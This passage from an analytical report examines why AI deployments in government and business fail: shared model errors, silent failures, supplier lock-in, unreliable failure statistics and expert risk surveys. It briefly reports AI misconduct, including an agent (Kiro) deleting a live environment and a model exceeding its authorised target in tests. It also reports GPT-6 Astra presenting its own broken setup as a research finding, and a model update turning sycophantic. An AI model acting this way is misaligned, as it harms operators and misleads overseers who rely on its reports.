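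The obvious countermeasure to skill loss is for staff to work regularly without the model, which also shows how much the organisation could still do by hand. There is little evidence that this preserves skill among people who use language models. Rehiring staff, as some companies did after AI-related cuts, is slower and works only while people with the old skills are still available.

### When the measurements fail too

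A silent failure is one that an organisation's own measurements do not reveal, because they are faulty or missing. *Evaluation Blindness* (Bajaj, 2026) classified 36 AI incidents from court documents, regulatory filings and published reviews, and found that 53% were silent. These usually came to light weeks or months later, through an audit or a complaint. The 53% figure is only a rough guide. Bajaj is a single independent researcher, and the sample includes the British Post Office's Horizon scandal, which involved accounting software that predates language models. Any list of public incidents also omits undiscovered failures.

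Officials could not have relied on the VA's incident reports or New York's accuracy figures to reveal their chatbots' errors. Bajaj distinguishes failures that a missing check would reveal from those that no available measurement can detect. The VA and New York both had the first, easier kind, since the VA could add an AI category to its form and New York could correct a calculation.

The rise from 1.0% to 1.2% in the hypothetical office is much harder to detect. To have an 80% chance of detecting it with a standard statistical test, the office would have to audit about 43,000 finished documents under each model. At its original rate of 1,000 a month, it would take three and a half years to produce that many under the first model. Meanwhile, its other figures would all improve, with higher model accuracy, faster review and a lower cost per document.

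The office could learn much more by measuring the two parts of the escaped-error rate separately. Auditing a few hundred raw drafts before review would easily distinguish a 10% error rate from a 2% one. To test the reviewers, a manager could plant 50 known errors in the month's work, count how many they find, and remove the rest before anything goes out. Careful reviewers would find about 45, and the relaxed ones about 20. Planted errors also give managers something to reward other than overall accuracy, and give reviewers more errors to find. But they may be easier to spot than real errors, so the results could overstate how many real errors reviewers catch.

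An office needs stronger evidence before it drops review altogether. To be 95% confident that a model gets fewer than 1% of documents wrong, it has to check about 300 in a row and find no errors. Lijo gives the general rule that the number of documents to check is three divided by the acceptable error rate. The office has to start the check again when the supplier changes the model.

### When everyone uses the same few models

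An error matters more if many organisations make it at once, and different models tend to make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) compared pairs of models on two large collections of test results. When both models were wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 42% of the time in one collection and 60% in the other, at least about twice the baseline. Errors were more similar between models from the same developer, and also between more accurate models. Organisations that each pick one of the best models may therefore get less variety than they would expect from the number of suppliers.

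Models' errors can overlap more on specialised subjects. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), the models that failed a question chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. In *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, Chen (2026) tested 67 models from 21 providers on 330 mathematics problems. All 67 failed on 17 of the problems (5.2%), more than twice what the correlations between pairs of models would predict. Faulty answer keys might explain some of these failures, because they would make every model look wrong.

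A second model is therefore a weaker check than it appears. Suppose two models each accept 10% of false claims. If their errors were independent, both would accept the same false claim 1% of the time. With a correlation *ρ* between their errors, the rate is

0.1² + *ρ* × 0.1 × 0.9.

In *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026) used readings of internal activity to measure such correlations among 15 open models. They found a correlation of 0.36 for models from the same family and 0.26 for models from different families. In the example, those values give shared error rates of 4.2% and 3.3%, so choosing a different family helps a little but leaves most of the shared errors in place. The benefit was less certain in their tests, where pairs from different families accepted the same false claim slightly less often under one method of reading the models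 and slightly more often under another.

Results also depend on how an organisation combines the models. On the Colombian questions, a majority vote of 15 models was right 84.3% of the time, worse than the best single model at 90.5%. Yet at least one model was right on 98.4% of questions. A majority vote discards a correct answer when only a few models give it. Litvak's pooled checkers caught 93 errors because an objection from any one of them counted. An office will get more from a second model if it sends a document to a person whenever the models disagree, although it will then have more false alarms to deal with.

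Testers can detect some shared errors without knowing the right answer. Gorbett and colleagues ask two models to judge both a claim and its opposite, such as "sixty-one is larger than seventy-two" and "sixty-one is smaller than seventy-two". If both models accept both claims, both have made a mistake. The test can't detect a consistent mistake, where both models accept the false claim and reject the true one, so passing it does not show that the models are right.

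### Outages and simultaneous failures

An outage at one supplier can affect every organisation that relies on it. When AWS failed in October 2025, ChatGPT went down along with many other services. An agency with contracts for two models could lose both if they run on the same cloud. If the hypothetical office kept only enough staff to write 1,000 documents a month by hand, it could do a tenth of its new workload during an outage.

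A supplier's update can also change how a model behaves for every customer at once. *AI in Government* (prue, 2025) cites an update that made OpenAI's GPT-4o excessively agreeable in spring 2025. OpenAI acknowledged that it had no specific test for this before release. A model that tells officials what they want to hear would be a serious problem in government, though this update is not known to have distorted an official decision.

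prue goes much further and imagines several governments relying on similar models during a diplomatic crisis. The models all mistake minor military drills for preparations for war, and officials who are used to good advice follow their recommendations into a conflict. prue calls the scenario "somewhat absurd and imperfect". Each ingredient has some support, since models share errors and people sometimes defer to them. But there is no well-documented case of a shared model error causing failures across several sectors at the same time. Organisations also use models with different documents, instructions and procedures, which should make their errors less alike than those of models answering identical test questions.

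To reduce the risk, prue recommends buying from several suppliers and cites a US defence policy from the 1960s to the 1980s, which required that at least two factories could make critical electronic parts. The policy is a good precedent for handling outages, because a second factory can keep producing when the first one stops, but a weaker one for preventing errors, because two factories working from the same faulty design make the same faulty part. The test results suggest that rival language models share some of the same faults. Staff and records that do not depend on any model protect against both outages and shared errors, but cost more.

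### Cut-price federal deals and the cost of leaving

The US government has made it very cheap for agencies to start using language models. Under its OneGov agreements, the General Services Administration (GSA), which buys goods and services for other agencies, obtained ChatGPT for $1 per agency and Gemini for $0.47. By May 2026, the AI offers had made the technology available to about 3.4 million people across government, according to an official cited in FedScoop's *OneGov AI deals are ending* (2026). GSA credits AI tools with $1.4 billion of OneGov's savings.

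Lock-in occurs when leaving a supplier is so hard that the customer stays on worse terms. FedScoop reports that Jessica Tillipman, who studies government procurement law at George Washington University, sees this happening with the OneGov deals. The deals may not tie agencies to one product technically, she says, but lock-in through habit has already begun because staff have built their projects and routines around a tool and do not want to move them. She also argues that agencies could bargain best before the discounts ended.

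One precedent is Microsoft's offer of a free security upgrade to federal agencies after a series of cyberattacks in the early 2020s. ProPublica found that the agencies were effectively locked in, because switching to a competitor after the free trial would have been cumbersome and costly. Microsoft said its only aim was to answer an urgent government request for help.

The first renewals of the AI deals give a mixed picture:

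- **ChatGPT:** GSA replaced the $1 offer with billing by use at half price until the end of 2028, with no minimum spend, as Will (2026), in *OpenAI, GSA strike OneGov deal for ChatGPT through 2028*, reports.
- **Claude:** Agencies now pay for use at a 40% discount, also with no minimum, according to Wilkinson (2026), in *GSA expands OneGov agreement with Anthropic, touting steep discounts*.
- **Gemini:** Google extended its $0.47 offer until 28 February 2027, Will (2026), in *Google again extends GSA OneGov deal for Gemini*, reports.

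Agencies still get discounts and can leave at any time, so the terms are better than Tillipman feared. But an agency that paid $1 for ChatGPT now has a bill that grows with every question its staff ask, and Gartner analysts warn that such bills are hard to predict. Whether agencies are locked in will become clearer when the discounts end and they must choose between paying more and switching suppliers.

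Experience with Claude suggests that lock-in depends on how deeply an organisation has built a model into its work. Several civilian agencies stopped using it within days of the president's order, while the Pentagon, after its contract dispute with Anthropic, needed about seven months. Even a quick withdrawal can go wrong if staff turn to unapproved tools. In a Thomson Reuters study cited by FedScoop, 27% of government professionals said they already used them.

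Tillipman advises agencies to secure good terms early and "build the capacity to walk away". An agency could test that capacity by running one office on a rival model, or on none, for a day each quarter. GSA advises agencies to set limits on use and review their consumption regularly. This protects the budget, but an office that reaches the limit in the third week of the month has no model until the next month. Billing by use also makes every additional check cost money, so an agency trying to save may be tempted to drop the second model that reviews the first.

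## How common the failures are and whether better models end them

Well-documented failures show how a deployment can go wrong, but not how often this happens. The seven cases are known in detail because someone examined them closely, whereas people have no reason to write about an office where a model has sorted letters without trouble for a year.

### Why a list of incidents gives no failure rate

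If organisations run *N* deployments, a share *q* of them fail, and a share *s* of the failures become public, the number of known failures is

*N* × *q* × *s*.

Outsiders can count only the result. Suppose reporters and researchers have documented 100 failures.

| Deployments | Share of failures that become public | Implied failure rate |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 50% | 2% |
| 10,000 | 2% | 50% |
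| 1,000,000 | 50% | 0.02% |
| 1,000,000 | 2% | 0.5% |

The same hundred reports are consistent with every row of the table, although the highest rate is 2,500 times the lowest. The share of failures that becomes public could well be small. The organisation's own measurements had missed more than half of the incidents Bajaj classified.

Calculating a failure rate requires both the number of uses and the number of failures, and the government and court data each provide only one. The US inventory lists 3,611 federal uses of AI but does not record which of them failed. Charlotin has found more than 2,000 court cases with hallucinated material, but nobody counts the filings that lawyers draft with AI without such errors.

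Trends are hard to interpret for the same reason. Stanford University's AI Index (2025) reported 233 entries in the AI Incident Database for 2024, 56% more than the year before. Over the same period, the share of organisations that told the consulting firm McKinsey they used AI rose from 55% to 78%, a 42% increase. Wider use could explain most of the growth in incidents. Many of the entries also concern deepfakes and other misuse, in which the AI did what its user wanted.

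Incident databases are better for learning what kinds of failure occur and how organisations respond, and Popchanovska and colleagues used them this way. A single clear case can justify a safeguard if the possible harm is serious enough, whatever the failure rate.

### What the 95% figure measured

The most quoted failure rate comes from *The GenAI Divide*, which Project NANDA at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology published in July 2025. It reported that 95% of organisations were getting no return on generative AI. Headlines changed this to 95% of corporate AI pilots failing.

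The researchers interviewed people at 52 organisations, surveyed 153 senior leaders at four industry conferences, and reviewed more than 300 publicly announced AI projects. The sample of companies was not random, and the results came from what people told the researchers rather than from company accounts. To count as a success, a tool had to get beyond the pilot stage and have a marked effect on productivity or profit after six months. A tool that saved each employee a few minutes a day might not have qualified.

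The 95% figure also uses a different denominator from the headlines. It is a share of all the organisations, including those that never tried the kind of tool in question.

| Share of organisations that | Task-specific AI tools | General chatbots |
|---|---|---|
| Investigated them | 60% | 80% |
| Ran a pilot | 20% | 50% |
| Implemented them successfully | 5% | 40% |
| Succeeded, among those that ran a pilot | 25% | 80% |

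The last row is calculated from the two above it. For task-specific tools, 40% of organisations never investigated one, another 40% investigated but did not run a pilot, and 15% ran an unsuccessful pilot. On these figures, three-quarters of pilots of task-specific tools failed, compared with a fifth of pilots of general chatbots. A 75% failure rate is still poor, but it comes from a small number of organisations and could easily be far off.

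A failed pilot is also different from a premature deployment. A company that tries a tool on a small scale, finds it disappointing and stops has used the pilot as intended. In a 2025 survey of about 1,000 firms by S&P Global, a financial data company, 42% had abandoned most of their AI projects, up from 17% a year earlier. The increase could mean that AI was disappointing more companies, or that companies had become quicker to drop projects that did not work. A premature deployment may even look like a success in such surveys, since a company can save money with a chatbot that misinforms its customers.

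The survey by Yotzov and colleagues is larger and more careful, and about nine in ten of its firms reported no effect from AI on employment or productivity. Having no measurable effect is different from doing harm, however. Surveys of company results can show that financial benefits have come slowly, but they don't show how often the tools make serious mistakes.

### The case for deploying early

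An organisation that waits keeps whatever errors and delays it already has. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) give the example of people resisting self-driving cars even though the cars are safer than human drivers. They accept that slowing down can give people time to shape a technology, but object to preserving existing arrangements for their own sake.

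One of the best-measured deployments of a language model supports their point. Clinicians at Penda Health, which runs primary care clinics in Nairobi, used a tool built on OpenAI's GPT-4o that checked their notes during a visit and warned them of likely mistakes. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) compared visits by clinicians with and without the tool, covering 39,849 visits at 15 clinics. Independent physicians then looked for errors in a sample of the visits.

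Clinicians with the tool made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors. The researchers estimated that using it at all of Penda's clinics would prevent diagnostic errors in 22,000 visits a year. If that is 16% of the total, clinicians working alone make such errors in almost 140,000 visits a year, and errors would remain in more than 115,000 with the tool. OpenAI took part in the study, and patients' reports of their recovery did not differ significantly between the groups. Still, the study included a comparison with human performance on the same task, which none of the seven cases had.

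Penda also found a problem through using the tool that a laboratory test would probably have missed. At first, clinicians left many of the tool's most serious warnings unresolved. They responded to more of them after Penda appointed colleagues to promote the tool and began tracking how each clinician dealt with warnings. Penda could take the risk of learning while using the tool because it added a check to the clinicians' work and left the decisions to them. An agency that dismisses its reviewers on launch day lacks that protection while it learns.

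The harm from delaying deployment depends on how long the delay lasts. Suppose an office's staff get 8% of 10,000 monthly cases wrong, and a model with a reviewer would get 5% wrong. Waiting six months would then lead to 1,800 avoidable errors. But if the model and reviewer would get 15% wrong, launching at once and noticing the problem after six months would add 4,200 errors. Two weeks spent checking 300 cases would easily distinguish a 5% error rate from a 15% one, and would lead to at most 150 avoidable errors. So the case for early deployment is a strong reason not to wait a year for a better model, but a weak reason to skip a two-week test.

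### Which failures a newer model would avoid

Suppliers have since replaced most of the models behind these failures, so some of the problems may already be solved. The table gives a judgement on whether each failure would still have happened if the organisation had used a leading model from late 2026 and, unless stated, changed nothing else.

| Failure | Would a newer model avoid it? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
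| The VA contract tool read only the first 10,000 characters | Yes, if given the whole contract | Leading models can read far longer documents |
| The same tool valued 1,100 contracts at $34 million each | Mostly | This was largely simple misreading, but outdated copies would still mislead it |
| Deloitte's tools invented books | Mostly, with a search tool | The model could look a title up, though it could still misread a real source |
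| ChatGPT linked an orchestra's recordings to DEI | Not reliably | DOGE had not defined DEI |
| The VA tool judged which work staff could take over | No | The contracts did not contain the answer |
| Kiro deleted a live environment | Less likely to happen | The engineer's role would still permit it |
| A military database listed a school as a naval base | Only by checking another source | The error was in the data |
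| Commonwealth Bank cut jobs it still needed | No | The bank misjudged how much work would remain |

A newer model mainly removes errors in reading and recall. It might also help with an undefined criterion by prompting the user to clarify it, but DOGE's instruction to start with yes or no left little opportunity for that.

Excess permissions are harder to judge, because models have improved at staying within limits. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* describes a test in which an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, went beyond its authorised target 48% of the time when it ran without its usual safeguards, compared with 0% for GPT-6 Astra. That is a large improvement, but if the test had, say, 100 runs, a 0% result would be compatible with a true rate of up to 3%. A model that never exceeds its permissions could still have caused Amazon's outage, because Kiro's permissions allowed the deletion.

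Switching to another leading supplier may not help much either. Toloka's *Fable 5 reset the leaderboard. The blind spots didn't move* reports on tasks that required AI agents to follow a company's policies. When models from two developers failed the same task, they shared at least one identical error 71% of the time, against a baseline of 30%. Toloka sells data and testing to AI developers, so it benefits if customers believe models have blind spots. But the result agrees with the earlier research on shared errors and suggests that newer models have not ended the problem.

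### What late-2026 models do with real work

In October 2026, the research group Epoch AI gave six models 11 realistic tasks based on its own staff's jobs, such as designing graphics and drafting short research articles (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). Epoch graded the results by the standards it applies to employees. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that the top models, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the requirements on average.

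Hong and colleagues write that Epoch would have rejected or sent back the work on every one of these tasks if a person had submitted it, so a score of 65% does not mean that the models could take over 65% of the work. In one experiment, GPT-6 Astra set a text limit so low that 22% of the runs could not return any answer. It then presented the missing answers as an important finding about the models it was testing, and a reader who saw only the write-up might have believed it.

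Epoch repeated the exercise with six newer models in November. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) found that none of them met Epoch's employee standard on any task. Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82% and GPT-6.2 Astra 65%, although the two roughly tie on Epoch's index of general capability. Employers therefore have good reason to distrust general rankings and test models on the work they need done. Two Claude models did reach a contractor's level at analysing a data centre. In research tasks, the models tended to reuse existing ideas, rely on first attempts and miss the key findings. They also preferred their own output to better work by people, which is a serious weakness if an organisation wants to use them as reviewers.

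If the two rounds are comparable, Anthropic's best score rose by 17 points in less than a month, so any verdict based on these tests may soon be out of date. Epoch has already partly automated one job, making basic charts, because Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable chart on the first attempt. The tests are small and cover a single employer, whose staff were grading models that could take over their jobs. A draft that meets 82% of the requirements can also save a lot of time if a person finishes it.

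AI agents are also improving quickly at freelance work but remain unreliable. The Remote Labor Index measures how often they complete paid projects, such as architecture, video and data analysis, at least as well as a professional did, as judged by people. The best rate rose from 2.5% at the benchmark's release to 15.8% for Claude Fable 5 by July 2026, according to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*.

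Even a high score on such benchmarks would not show that a model can do a whole job. Brand and Burnham (2026) point out in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* that the tasks are well defined and largely self-contained. An employee has to find out what the task is, who holds the missing document and which of two conflicting instructions applies, but in a benchmark these questions are usually settled in advance. Epoch AI's *How close is AI to taking my job* notes that GPT-5.2 matched industry experts on GDPval, OpenAI's test of professional tasks, while AI's effects on the economy remained muted.

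### Tasks with checkable answers

Kapoor and colleagues see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on verifiable tasks and on open-ended ones. A task is verifiable if it is easy to check whether the result is right, as when a computer program must pass a set of tests. Developers can train models on huge numbers of these tasks because software can mark the results. Open-ended work, such as choosing a research question or judging a grant application, has no comparable automatic check.

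Their own evidence comes from an experiment in which leading agents tried to do open-ended AI research, and expert reviewers "unambiguously rejected" the resulting papers. Epoch's October results are consistent with this, since the models did better at coding and data analysis than at tasks that required judgement. By contrast, it is always clear whether a player has won the strategy game Slay the Spire, and Mantell and Stewart report that in six months the best models went from struggling to beat it to winning over 90% of runs at its basic difficulty.

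It is easier to show that the gap exists than that it is growing. Scores on the Remote Labor Index have risen quickly even though people have to judge the work, and no common scale exists for comparing a sixfold rise from a very low base with a jump in a game's win rate. Kapoor and colleagues made the argument while announcing a new research organisation founded on this view, but they plan to repeat their experiments with newer models, which could prove them wrong.

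If they are right, the intermediate term will end much sooner for some office tasks than for others. A contract's value can be verified in a public database, but whether a hospital can do without the contract is an open-ended question. The agents that ported Bun could check their work against its test suite, but there is no comparable test for a benefits decision that depends on a claimant's circumstances. A checkable task can still go wrong if nobody checks it, as happened with Deloitte's invented books.

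Kapoor and colleagues also expect the pace of AI's effects to depend more on how quickly people and organisations change than on what the models can do. Better models alone are therefore unlikely to end the failures. A supplier can release a model that handles long contracts well, but the agency still has to decide what makes a contract dispensable and who may cancel one.

### What 272 experts expected

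In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) asked 272 AI experts from 37 countries about 24 risks over the five years to 2030. They used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, see each other's ratings and reasons, and can then revise their answers. The three rounds ran from September to November 2025, and 214 experts completed all of them. Experts rated severity only for the risks they knew about, so the number of raters ranged from 34 to 163 depending on the risk.

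For each risk, the experts divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic. Catastrophic meant, for example, more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses. On that scale, the strike on the school in Minab would count as severe, the level below catastrophic. The experts did this twice, first assuming that organisations and governments would carry on as they were, and then assuming that they would take pragmatic, cost-effective precautions.

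One of the 24 risks was a lack of capability or robustness, meaning AI that does not perform reliably as conditions vary. It was not among the five most severe, which had average ratings between 3.44 and 3.49 on a scale from 1 to 5. Assuming precautions were taken, the experts gave every risk at least a 5% chance of catastrophe and only five others more than 10%, so their estimate for this one was between about 5% and 10%. That is high for something as mundane as unreliable software, though it is much easier to imagine such software causing a loss of $100 billion than a million deaths.

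The experts were more worried about competitive dynamics, which they rated among the most severe risks, at 3.49. This category covers AI developers and states that race to build and deploy AI and may therefore release "unsafe and error-prone systems". The experts gave it a 16.6% chance of catastrophe without new precautions (margin of error 12.0% to 21.6%) and a 7% chance with them. They seem to have thought that precautions could greatly reduce this risk, although a higher initial estimate also leaves more room for reduction.

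Overreliance on AI, including automation bias, ranked 20th for severity but eighth when all the experts named their three greatest concerns. Saeri and colleagues suggest that people may find risks outside their own field more striking, or that the severity scale missed something that worried them.

Most experts expected a typical risk to cause substantial harm, but they disagreed most sharply about how likely a catastrophe was. When rating who was vulnerable, they agreed more about the extremes than about middling cases. By the researchers' strict definition, 81% of "extremely vulnerable" ratings reached consensus, compared with 14% of "moderately vulnerable" ratings.

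These probabilities are the experts' beliefs, not observed frequencies. People who volunteer for a survey on AI risk may be unusually worried about it, and specialists often give extreme outcomes higher probabilities than skilled forecasters do. The experts also answered about a year before the late-2026 models came out. Commonwealth Bank paid for the study and reviewed its design. It had reversed its own AI-related job cuts shortly before the first round, but Saeri and colleagues say the bank did not influence the results.

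The experts considered AI users and members of the public the most vulnerable to nearly every risk, but gave them at most moderate responsibility for dealing with those risks. They assigned the main responsibility to the developers of general-purpose models and to governments, regulators and standards bodies. New York's city government instead put the responsibility on users when it told business owners to check its chatbot's answers themselves.
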